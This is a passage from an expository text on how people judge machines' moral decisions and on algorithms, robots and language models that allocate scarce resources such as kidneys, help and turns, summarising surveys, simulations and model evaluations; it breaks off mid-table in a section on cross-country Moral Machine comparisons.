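Sometimes people are more lenient towards the machine. Sundvall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants blamed an AI system less than a human pilot for disobeying an order to launch a missile strike that could kill bystanders. In another, participants judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human nurse for medicating a patient by force, but at least as favourably as the human nurse for refusing. A pilot who disobeys breaks a commitment to superiors that people may not expect of a machine. How people judge a machine compared with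 a human therefore depends partly on the role it has taken over.

The evidence is mixed on the footbridge version of the trolley problem, in which the only way to save several people is to push someone in front of the trolley. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* covers experiments by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues that found no difference between humans and AI in this case. But Chen and Xie cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu in which more people thought a robot should make this kind of sacrifice than thought a human should.

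People seem to apply mostly the same moral norms to machines and humans, but they are often less forgiving when a machine violates one. In the boat experiments, this difference nearly disappeared when the lifeguard saved the innocent, and it was absent when one guilty and one innocent person were in the water. In the mine-train experiment, it disappeared when participants said what a repairman or a robot should do and nobody mentioned the engineers. It is more likely to appear when researchers ask about blame for doing nothing, or about a rescue that most people already consider wrong.

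One study suggests that the norms themselves can differ for AIs and humans. Chen and Xie report that in Kneer and Viehoff's 2025 study of scarce resources, people were more likely to prefer a fair distribution over the one that would do the most good when an AI was choosing than when a human was. A designer who copied what people expect of a human in that situation might build a machine that many of them consider unfair.

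## Allocating kidneys by public judgement

A designer can also deliberately build public expectations into a machine. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, which first appeared as a shorter paper in 2018. They asked people which patients should get a kidney, then used the answers in a program that arranges transplants, which they tested only in simulation.

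### How a kidney exchange works

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would give them one but whose kidney is incompatible, often because of blood type. A type O donor can give to anyone, a type A donor to A or AB patients, a type B donor to B or AB patients, and an AB donor only to AB patients. Suppose one patient has type A blood and a type B donor, and another has type B blood and a type A donor. Each donor can give to the other patient but not to their own, so the two pairs swap donors.

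Larger swaps form a cycle. With three pairs, the first donor gives to the second patient, the second donor to the third patient, and the third donor to the first patient. Surgeons carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney. This limits most exchanges to cycles of two, three or four pairs. Exchanges can also form chains, which begin with a donor who has no patient and is willing to give to a stranger.

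Exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms to find these swaps. The algorithm lists the possible cycles and chains and solves

maximise Σ w_c x_c, with each pair in at most one chosen cycle or chain

where x_c is 1 if the algorithm uses cycle or chain c and 0 if it does not, and w_c is the total weight of the transplants in it. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants. Most real exchanges use other weights, which a committee chooses. The American exchange, for example, considers whether a patient has donated an organ in the past.

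Now suppose a third pair joins the first two, again with a type B patient and a type A donor. The exchange can save the type A patient and only one of the two type B patients. Both solutions give two transplants, and the standard algorithm picks between them depending on the details of the software. Freedman and colleagues used public judgement only for ties like this. Their algorithm would choose a three-way cycle over a two-way swap, whoever the patients were. They had never asked respondents whether one favoured patient should count for more than two others.

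### From choices to scores

The researchers first asked 100 online workers to name four facts about patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, compared with 53 and 5 for habits such as drinking and diet, and 44 and 9 for general health. Dependants came fourth, with 18 mentions in favour, and a criminal record had nine. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its total. Open questions also miss things that people would accept but don't think of, so the nine mentions do not show that most people would ignore a criminal record.

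A second survey used the three most popular attributes, with two values each. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight profiles and 28 pairs. Another 289 online workers saw all 28 pairs and had to choose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney.

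Freedman and colleagues converted these choices into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players. If patient i has a score of pᵢ and patient j has a score of pⱼ, then

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

For example, if one patient has a score of 1 and the other a score of 0.25, respondents choose the first patient 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80 per cent of the time. Only the ratio matters, so scores of 4 and 1 would give the same result.

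A computer finds the scores that fit all the pairs best, though they rarely fit perfectly. Suppose 63 per cent of people choose A over B, 72 per cent choose A over C, and 58 per cent choose B over C. The best scores are 1 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C, which predict 64, 71 and 59 per cent. The table gives the real results, with the top score set at 1.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of contests won | Score |
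|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The top score is more than four times the second, which means that about four in five respondents would choose the first patient over the second, however slight their preference. It doesn't mean that they thought the first patient's life was worth four times as much.

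Age mattered most. According to the scores, about 60 per cent of people would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. If the younger patient also had cancer, about 66 per cent would choose the older one. The researchers also fitted a simpler model, in which each attribute multiplies a patient's score by a fixed amount: about 0.09 for being 70, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.29 for cancer. The published table seems to list this model's scores against the wrong profiles, but when the scores are matched to the right profiles, both models rank the eight patients in the same order.

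### Who gained and who lost

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach that number.

Freedman and colleagues compared their algorithm with the standard one in a simulation modelled where possible on the American kidney exchange. Pairs joined and left every day. The researchers had half of the planned transplants fall through, since late medical or practical problems often stop real ones. They ran each algorithm 20 times, simulating five years each time.

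Both algorithms matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs overall, so favouring some patients did not reduce the number who found a match. The standard algorithm matched all eight profiles at about the same rate, while the adapted one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Compared with the standard algorithm, the adapted one matched the top three profiles in the table substantially more often and the bottom three substantially less often.

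This effect is large for a tiebreaker, probably because it builds up as the exchange runs every day. Under the standard algorithm, someone who loses a tie today may win one next week, but under the adapted algorithm, a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer loses every tie with a patient of any other profile. These patients can predict that they will lose, like the few islanders in the south of Taurek's island.

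Nearly all of the effect fell on pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. A type O patient can only receive a type O kidney, and an AB donor can only give to an AB patient, so these pairs compete for a small number of matches. Both algorithms matched the other pairs at similarly high rates, whatever the patient's profile. The change would therefore barely affect a 70-year-old heavy drinker's chances of a match if he had type A blood and a type B donor, but it could greatly reduce them if he had type O blood. The survey never mentioned blood types, so respondents could not have known that their answers would mainly affect patients who were already hard to match.

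The researchers then replaced the scores with almost equal ones, from 1 for the top profile down to 0.993 for the bottom, in steps of 0.001. The results barely changed. When the algorithm must choose between two patients, it picks the one with the higher score, whether the gap is 0.001 or 0.9.

The size of the gap between scores matters only when two solutions differ by more than one patient. Suppose one solution saves one patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile, and the other saves two patients with the second profile. With the original scores, the totals are 1.003 and 0.472, so the algorithm chooses the first solution. With the almost equal scores, the totals are 1.993 and 1.998, so it chooses the second. Such cases were apparently too rare, or too evenly balanced, to affect the overall rates.

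An exchange using this method would therefore not need very precise scores, but it would also ignore how divided people are. About 40 per cent would choose the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks over the healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily, yet the older patient loses every direct tie between them. A weighted lottery would give the older patient a chance of winning those ties.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. Online workers may not represent the public, and the workers had no expert to explain the prognosis for someone with skin cancer in remission. The researchers think patients, donors and hospital staff should all help set the weights.

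### When people would rather not choose

Some respondents may not have wanted to choose between patients. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues showed 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups. The 60 people in the first group had to choose a patient from each pair, while the 62 in the second could flip a coin instead. The second group flipped a coin in 29.6 per cent of their answers.

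Some people who flip a coin to decide between two patients do have a preference, although researchers often assume they have none. When everyone was forced to choose, the more popular patient received 83.4 per cent of the choices. Neither common way of handling coin flips reproduces that result. Splitting them equally between the two patients gives the more popular patient 77.3 per cent, and leaving them out gives 88.7 per cent.

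If the two groups had similar views, people who had to choose must have picked the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time in cases where they would otherwise have flipped a coin. Many people therefore seem to have had a slight preference that they did not want to act on. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker, but most would rather have flipped a coin. An exchange that ranked patients by forced choices would break every tie between two such patients in favour of the lighter drinker.

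To find out why people flip coins, the researchers gave another 132 people 40 random pairs of patients each. Twenty-six never flipped a coin. For each of the others, the researchers compared several explanations. In the simplest, a person gives each patient a value u, based on age, drinking and dependants, and tends to flip a coin when the two values differ by less than a threshold λ. In other explanations, a person tends to flip a coin when both patients have strong claims, when neither does, or when each is better than the other in some respect.

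The simplest explanation fitted best for 29 of the 106 people, and the one about two strong claims fitted best for 22. A neural network, which offers no explanation, fitted best for 30. With only 20 answers from each person, the results for individuals are uncertain, but they make it unlikely that everyone flips a coin for the same reason. The reason matters to anyone designing an exchange, because someone who thinks the patients are too similar would presumably welcome a lottery, while someone who wants to avoid responsibility might be just as happy for a doctor to decide.

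### Different reasons and changing answers

People can also make the same choice for different reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about how to allocate kidneys. Almost all mentioned age early on, usually because a younger patient would benefit for longer. But several worried about age discrimination, and two would give lower priority only to patients much older than the others.

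Many people thought dependants should count, because a transplant would also help the patient's family. Others thought this was unfair to people without children. Those who did count dependants counted them in different ways. One person considered only whether a patient had any, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two.

Participants also disagreed about drinking and smoking. Some asked whether the patient would take care of a new kidney. Others held patients responsible for damage they had been warned about. Both groups would choose a light drinker over a heavy one, so a survey like Freedman's cannot distinguish them. They could disagree about a heavy drinker who had stopped for good, since that patient might look after the kidney well but would still have caused the damage.

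Some participants used rules that a fixed weight for each attribute cannot represent. For example, several thought waiting time mattered only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview. One first said a patient's ability to work should not matter, but then found it hard to ignore because it seemed to indicate quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their judgements. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted people to use it cautiously and supervise it closely.

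People's answers also change from one day to the next. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order and layout. Individuals gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, but departed from it 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average when people were divided.

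In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found a similar range of 6 to 20 per cent among 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Answers were least stable when each patient had several advantages over the other. The researchers also trained a neural network on some of each person's choices and tested it on others. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent, and its predictions for the least consistent generally got worse over time.

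If these changes are random, they largely cancel out in a survey of 289 people, so they are a bigger problem for a program that imitates one doctor than for Freedman's ranking. They don't cancel out if many people change in the same direction, and in the larger study about half of the participants came to rely on fewer attributes in later sessions. If these participants had worked out what mattered most to them, their later answers are a better guide, but if they were tired, their earlier answers are. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

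### Language models choosing between the same patients

A language model can answer these questions without getting tired, and hospitals already use such models for paperwork and diagnosis. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

The researchers first presented 14 pairs of patients from McElfresh's work to each model 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models nearly always chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. Their choices were less predictable when the number of dependants differed. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependants, whereas most people chose the patient with more.

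People disagreed with one another much more than each model disagreed with itself. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3 per cent of their answers. The rate at which models departed from their own usual answer ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 6.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A hospital that consulted one model would therefore get much the same answer for every similar pair of patients, including pairs that divide the public.

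The models also judged the eight profiles from Freedman's survey, 30 times each. They all agreed with people about the top two and the bottom two but differed on the four in between. People usually put age before drinking, while many models did the opposite. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even when that meant choosing a heavy drinker with cancer over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. About two-thirds of people would choose the older patient in that case. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

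These priorities depended partly on how the questions were asked. The models normally saw their earlier questions and answers, as a human participant would remember them. When the researchers asked about the same patients but put each question in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. On the 14 simpler pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model whose choices stayed the same however the researchers rearranged the questions.

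The models rarely flipped a coin when they could. To change this, Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by McElfresh's participants. When there was no coin option, the best model, Qwen 3 14B, correctly predicted 77 per cent of the participants' other choices, up from 58 per cent before training. A decision tree, a much simpler program, scored 78 per cent. Training on answers that included coin flips made the models flip coins more often, but more than 60 per cent of their flips were for pairs where the participant had chosen one of the two.

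### Patients who damaged their own kidneys

Newer models behaved very differently when patients had damaged their own health. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, for a total of 19 versions. Each version answered every set of questions ten times.

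In the main scenario, two patients need the same kidney. Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs, which can cause kidney failure, and Patient A did not. B has stopped, is unlikely to start again and has the same prospects as A, so the only reason to favour A is B's past behaviour. The models could choose A, choose B or decide randomly, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study.

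| Answer | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to Patient A | 67.6% | about 16% |
| Decided randomly | about 29% | 82.6% |

In a scenario similar to B's, the models rated the patient's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as people's average of 4.42. But when Hosseini and colleagues asked whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of that behaviour, agreement averaged 5.6 out of 7 for the models and 3.9 for people. The "gap" in the paper's title is between judging B responsible and letting B bear the consequences.

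Extended reasoning did not close the gap. It raised the ratings of B's responsibility in most models tested with and without it, but versions that used it chose Patient A only 9.4 per cent of the time, compared with 24.7 per cent for the others. In their written reasoning, the models usually described B as responsible but disregarded this in favour of equal treatment. Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4 mini gave the kidney to B about 20 per cent of the time, a choice made by only 3.2 per cent of people.

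The models' answers also depended more than people's on what B had known. Among model versions without extended reasoning, the share choosing A fell from 37.4 per cent when B knew the risks to 12.6 per cent when B had no easy way of finding out, while people's answers hardly changed. The models' answers seem more defensible here, because it is hard to see why someone should be denied a kidney for ignoring a danger they could not easily have discovered.

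The new results appear to contradict the earlier finding that models rarely flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues changed the wording from "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" and got the same result, so the wording does not explain the difference. They suggest that heavy drinking gave the models in the earlier study a medical reason to choose, because it might have meant that a new kidney would not last. The new scenario removed that reason. The interviewees made the same distinction between looking forward and looking back. The two studies also used mostly different models, so newer training may explain some of the change.

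A further test supports this explanation only weakly. When the patients needed a hip replacement and smoking made the operation riskier, the models chose the non-smoker 23 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent when the patients needed a kidney. The increase was not statistically significant, and a few models accounted for most of it.

If a hospital wants to predict what the public would choose, a model that recommends a random decision is usually wrong, but its recommendation is defensible as moral advice. Philosophers disagree about whether fault should affect access to treatment, and nearly a third of people would also leave the choice to chance. A hospital that followed this advice should draw lots itself rather than let the model pick the recipient, since language models were poor at making random choices in research cited by Dickerson and colleagues.

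## Robots that divide their help among people

Most machines that divide something scarce among people will cause smaller losses than a kidney lottery, where a patient who loses may die before the next kidney becomes available. For example, a robot may make one worker wait for a part while it serves another. The same people often face these non-fatal scarcity dilemmas repeatedly, so each person's share over time matters as well as who goes first.

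### A robot that hands out blocks

In *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018) asked 62 pairs of people, most of them students, to build the tallest tower they could from 20 wooden blocks. A robot arm handed out the blocks one at a time, and only the partner who received a block could place it. In 32 pairs each partner got ten blocks, and in the other 30 one partner got 13 and the other seven. The experimenters operated the arm by remote control in a fixed sequence, but they told participants that the robot had learned from hundreds of earlier pairs and would give each block to whoever could best help the team.

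Participants then rated their relationship with their partner on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.16 in the equal pairs and 5.65 in the unequal ones (d = 0.73). Tower height did not differ significantly, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

The division of blocks may not fully explain the ratings, because partners in the unequal pairs also received different amounts of money. The experimenters gave every pair an $8 bonus, split $4 and $4 in the equal pairs and $6 and $2 in the unequal ones. The unequal pairs' money was divided less evenly than their blocks, since a 13 to 7 split of the bonus would have been $5.20 and $2.80. Participants got the money before they rated each other, so some may have resented the pay more than the robot. The researchers also averaged the two partners' ratings, so the results don't show whether the person with seven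 blocks was unhappier than the person with 13.

Participants found reasons for the order in which the robot gave out blocks, although there were none. One thought the robot had chosen them because they handled the blocks gently, and another thought it had responded to their ideas. In a video, a woman holds out her hand for the next block, but the robot puts it in front of her partner. She tenses and withdraws her hand, he looks embarrassed, and they smile at each other. If people think a robot rewards skill, being passed over can feel like a judgement on their ability.

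### A guaranteed minimum share

A robot may have a good reason to favour one person. If it supplies parts to a fast worker and a slow one, helping the fast worker may get more done. At first, though, it does not know who is faster. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must spend coins on several slot machines to find out which pays best. A standard solution gives each person i a score and picks whoever has the highest:

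score(i) = average result so far + 2√(ln T / nᵢ)

Here T is the total number of turns in the task and nᵢ is the number person i has had. The second term is larger for people who have had few turns, so a bad start does not rule anyone out. But in a long task, the weaker person eventually gets hardly any turns.

In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019) added a guaranteed minimum share for each person. With two people and a guarantee of 25 per cent, the algorithm works in rounds of four turns. It reserves the first turn for one person and the third for the other, and gives the second and fourth to whoever has the higher score. With a guarantee of 33 per cent, only one turn in three goes to the higher scorer, and with 50 per cent the two people alternate.

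Another version provides the guarantee by chance, so a guarantee of 25 per cent gives the weaker person a one in four chance of getting each turn, much as David would have a small chance of getting the drug in a weighted lottery. But that person would have about a 10 per cent chance (0.75⁸) of missing any given eight turns in a row, whereas the fixed timetable never makes anyone wait that long.

The researchers tested the fixed version on 282 online workers, who played Tetris in pairs and tried to raise their team's score. On each of 30 turns, the algorithm gave one player control of seven falling pieces. Each pair had a guarantee of 25, 33 or 50 per cent.

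No pair played without a guarantee, because in trial runs the unrestricted algorithm had divided the turns much as the 25 per cent version did. The formula suggests why. Suppose one player averages 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other 0.4. After 18 turns for the first and 12 for the second, their scores are almost equal, at 0.6 + 0.87 and 0.4 + 1.06. So even without a guarantee, the weaker player would get about 12 turns out of 30. The experiment cannot show how people would react to a robot that had almost stopped helping them after months of work.

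Players who did worse than their partner trusted the system more with a 33 per cent guarantee than with a 25 per cent one. Their trust was also higher with 50 per cent than with 25 per cent, but that difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that the guarantee affected trust at all is borderline. The published test statistic implies that differences at least this large would occur about 4.5 per cent of the time if the guarantee had no effect, although the paper gives 2.5 per cent.

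Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three guarantees. But with the 25 per cent guarantee, weaker players rated their own treatment at 3.97 out of 7, compared with 4.82 for their partners. One player noticed that the more competent partner was getting more turns, "Which makes sense but was why it felt unfair."

Claure and colleagues found no significant difference in the team's score between smaller and larger guarantees, although they had expected larger ones to lower it by giving more turns to the weaker player. The median score was higher with larger guarantees. Weaker players scored less per turn with the 25 per cent guarantee, perhaps because they stopped trying.

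The advantage of favouring the stronger player could disappear if the weaker one makes less effort as a result. Suppose the stronger player scores 180 points a turn and the weaker one 120. Giving the stronger player three-quarters of the turns produces an average of 0.75 × 180 + 0.25 × 120 = 165 points, compared with 150 if they alternate. But if the weaker player becomes discouraged and scores only 60, the unequal split also averages 150. With a larger gap in skill, favouring the stronger player would still produce a higher average, so equal shares could reduce a factory's output.

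### Whether people want a program to set priorities

In both experiments people had to accept the machine's decisions. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues asked people in Britain whether a program should make such decisions at all. They asked about waiting lists for non-emergency care such as physiotherapy, where low priority mainly means a longer wait.

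In a survey of 771 people, respondents agreed more strongly that it was acceptable to let staff decide (an average of 3.95 out of 5) than to let a program decide (2.93). They thought staff were better at understanding patients and feeling compassion, but that programs were less biased and made fewer errors.

The researchers then described a program's performance to another 153 people and asked them to compare the program with staff. Answers ranged from −3, strongly favouring staff, to 3, strongly favouring the program. When the two performed equally well, the average was −0.24. The table gives the averages when the program was better in one respect and equal in the others.

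| Program's advantage | Better than staff | Much better than staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| More intelligent decisions and better communication | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Less bias | 0.22 | 0.67 |

Any one of these advantages reversed the preference for staff, but even the largest average was less than a third of the way to strong support. Compassion mattered less. In a separate study of 300 people, a program with top marks for compassion and average marks for everything else still got less approval than staff with average marks on everything.

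In a further study of 310 people, some participants imagined that the decision-makers, whether staff or a program, had to follow fixed rules, and others imagined that the decision-makers wrote their own. This made no significant difference to whether participants preferred staff or a program, even though they expected more bias and more errors from decision-makers who wrote their own rules.

People will rarely have such clear information about a real program. The participants learned how well each option performed from an imaginary independent review, but a hospital may not discover for years that its program is biased. Some people in an earlier part of the research worried that an error in the code could go unnoticed. Rolison and colleagues also described an unbiased decision-maker as one that treats all patients the same. But an impartial decision-maker still needs a rule for ordering a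 waiting list, such as putting patients in the most pain first. The researchers did not ask which rule people wanted.

People may be more open to a machine deciding when they would otherwise have to decide themselves. In *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), participants chose between two real donations. By default, $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child, but participants could switch to a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A for seven children. They could also leave the decision to another person or, for other participants, to an AI. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

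In two experiments with 5,639 participants in total, people handed over the decision significantly more often when they could give it to an AI. They also rated AI's ability to make moral decisions more highly when they had the option of using it, particularly when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech think participants wanted to shed responsibility and convinced themselves to trust the AI. If so, a busy nurse might let a robot decide whom to visit first because it is a relief not to choose. The robot's popularity with nurses would then be poor evidence that it chooses well.

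The donations are not a purely everyday case, since malaria and vitamin A deficiency kill young children. Other research on non-fatal choices also involves fairly serious harm. The "low-stakes" dilemmas that Armbruster and colleagues used, for example, have substantial consequences even though nobody dies. People's judgements of such cases may not apply to a robot handing out wooden blocks.

### Whom a care robot should help first

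None of these experiments asked the public whether a care robot should favour the young, the larger group or people of high status. Jung and colleagues begin with a robot in a stroke ward that helps the older of two patients who both want a piece of bread, and a shop robot that greets a local customer before a foreign one. They use these examples to ask how a robot should decide, but did not survey anyone about them. Ng and Kasneci put similar cases to language models rather than to the public.

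Using results from the Moral Machine to fill this gap would be risky. Its users mostly spared the young, but many families serve the oldest person first at meals, and the same respondent could easily choose to save a child from a car but serve a grandmother first. Preferences about how many people to help might carry over better, since helping three people instead of one does more good whether the benefit is large or small. But if the robot can reach the remaining person five minutes later, many respondents may not care much about the order.

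A survey could test this by describing the same two people in a fatal case and in a non-fatal one. It would need to offer equal treatment as an answer, as Bigman and Gray did, and also offer taking turns. Without the option of taking turns, someone who wanted the robot to help the child tonight and the grandparent tomorrow would appear to favour the young.

### Taking turns, returning later and apologising

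When the loss is money, people can share it afterwards. In the German experiment by Bodenschatz and colleagues, a decider took the earnings of either one person or two, or let a computer choose at random. Suppose each of the three had earned the average of €8.70. If the decider took the money from one and the other two each gave that person €2.90, all three would end up with €5.80. Under the random draw, each would keep €4.35 on average. Sharing the loss therefore treats everyone equally and leaves each person with more than the draw would on average. The experiment did not offer this option, and it does not exist when the loss is a life.

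Taking turns can spread a loss over time, but only if the same people are involved again. A grandparent who waits tonight can have the companion robot's attention tomorrow. But alternating does nothing for a pedestrian killed by a driverless car, even if the next car swerves the other way. In the survey by Paulo and colleagues, it was the least popular of the three impartial rules for driverless cars.

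Strict alternation may send the robot to a calm grandparent on a night when the child is in distress. A guaranteed minimum share is more flexible. The robot could go to whoever needs it more each night, unless the other person has missed the last three nights. Each would then get at least one session in any four nights, and the robot would not need to consider age. Claure and colleagues point out that many timetables satisfy the same guarantee, and they did not test whether people prefer some to others.

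A person who is promised help later may never get it if more urgent cases keep arriving. On a waiting list, a patient with mild back pain could stay at the bottom for years while every newcomer with severe pain goes ahead. One remedy is to raise patients' priority the longer they wait. If the program scores urgency from 1 to 10 and adds a point for each month of waiting, a patient who started at 3 will tie with a newcomer at 5 after two months and move ahead of one after three. The hospital still has to decide how many months of mild pain should count as much as severe pain today.

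An apology doesn't give back the lost time, but it could change how people interpret the robot's choice. Participants in the tower experiment thought the robot was judging their skill, so being passed over might have hurt less if the robot had explained that it was following a fixed sequence. Neither that experiment nor the Tetris one tested apologies or explanations. An apology would probably lose its effect if the robot passed over the same person every night.

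A fair schedule will not seem fair to everyone. A grandparent with dementia may not remember last night's session or understand a promise about tomorrow. Some non-fatal harms are also permanent, such as the lung damage that threatens the guests in Ng and Kasneci's smoke-filled hotel. A robot that clears one corridor first cannot make up for harm to the guests in the other by starting with them next time.

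## Language models deciding whom a robot helps first

The tower robot followed a sequence that the experimenters had chosen, and the Tetris program used a formula. A robot that runs on a language model may have no such rule. When two people want help at once, the model decides, and the manufacturer may not know in advance whom it will favour. Researchers have tried to find out by giving language models the kinds of dilemmas they had given to people, starting with ones about driverless cars.

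### Driving dilemmas for language models

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 scenarios in the style of the Moral Machine. The models' preferences broadly resembled people's, for instance in saving humans over pets, but tended to be more uncompromising. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) tested 52 models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. GPT-4 had an effect of more than 0.9 for saving the larger group, which means it did so over 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for people. Other preferences varied between models. Later versions of GPT-3.5 were almost indifferent to age, and Claude 3 Opus favoured people of lower status. Newer versions were not reliably closer to human preferences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer than Claude 3 Sonnet, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was further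 away than Claude 3 Haiku.

To see whether language matters, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues translated 460 driving dilemmas into 107 languages with Google Translate and gave them to 19 models (*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, 2024). Few models came close to human preferences. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest away, mainly because it had all-or-nothing preferences where people's were moderate. Most models matched human preferences about as well in languages with few speakers as in widely spoken ones.

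Size seems to matter more than novelty. In January 2026 Takemoto published *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, which measures how far each model's nine AMCEs are from people's, with the same kind of formula that Awad and colleagues used for distances between countries. Across 75 versions of models, this distance D fell as the number of parameters S rose. (Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training.)

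D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is about 21 per cent closer to people (10^(−0.10) is about 0.79), and a model a thousand times larger is only about twice as close. Models that reason before answering also came closer, especially small ones. Once the analysis accounted for size, a model's release date made no difference, though nearly all the models came from 2024 and 2025.

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning made models more decisive on 27 trolley problems, but did not always bring their answers closer to people's online votes on the same problems. In one problem, the only way to save five people is to divert the trolley towards yourself. All the models chose to do so, while 62 per cent of the human votes were against it. This difference is hard to count against the models, because a language model has no body that the trolley could injure.

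### Nine robot scenarios

Ng and Kasneci moved from cars to robots. To find out where social robots work, they used nine research reviews that together covered about 8,000 studies. They then wrote nine scenarios set in care, education and public services. Each setting has one scenario about group size, one about age and one about status.

In one group-size scenario, a robot in a nursing home has time for a single therapy session. It can help three residents with dementia together or a fourth resident alone, and anyone left out faces a night of severe distress. In one age scenario, a kiosk robot can file one last application to renew government support, either for someone in their twenties recovering from an accident or for someone in their sixties with a degenerative condition. The other applicant will lose six months of support. In one status scenario, a robot can give a rehabilitation session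 after surgery to either a chief executive or a homeless patient, and the other patient's recovery will suffer.

Ng and Kasneci wrote each of nine scenarios in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, to represent the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. They used four styles of prompt, which made 144 prompts in all. Four models answered each prompt 100 times, giving 57,600 decisions. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and one that the paper calls DeepSeek R1. However, the paper's appendix identifies that last model as "deepseek-chat", which was the name of DeepSeek's general chat model. The tests took place in April 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four.

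Answer A always favoured the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status, and answer B the other side.

### Country scores and Kendall's tau

To judge the answers, Ng and Kasneci compared them with the Moral Machine results for the same four countries. They took their figures from the Moral Machine website, which rescales each country's AMCE so that the weakest preference among 117 countries becomes 0 and the strongest becomes 1:

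score = (country's AMCE − weakest AMCE) / (strongest AMCE − weakest AMCE)

| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

A score of 0 does not mean indifference. Japanese respondents had the weakest preference for larger groups, but their AMCE was still 0.374, which means they spared the larger group about 69 per cent of the time. Respondents in all four countries on average favoured larger groups, younger people and people of higher status, and the countries differed only in how strongly they did so.

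Ng and Kasneci then tested whether each model's answers put the countries in the same order as the scores. They used Kendall's τ (tau), which compares countries two at a time. The United States has a higher score for group size than Japan, so this pair is in the right order if the model helps the larger group more often in English than in Japanese. It is in the wrong order if the model does so less often, and tied if the rates are equal. Four countries make six pairs, and

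τ = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + tied)

The table shows how this works for four imaginary models. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of runs in which the robot helps the larger group.

| | USA | Mexico | China | Japan | Right | Wrong | Tied | τ |
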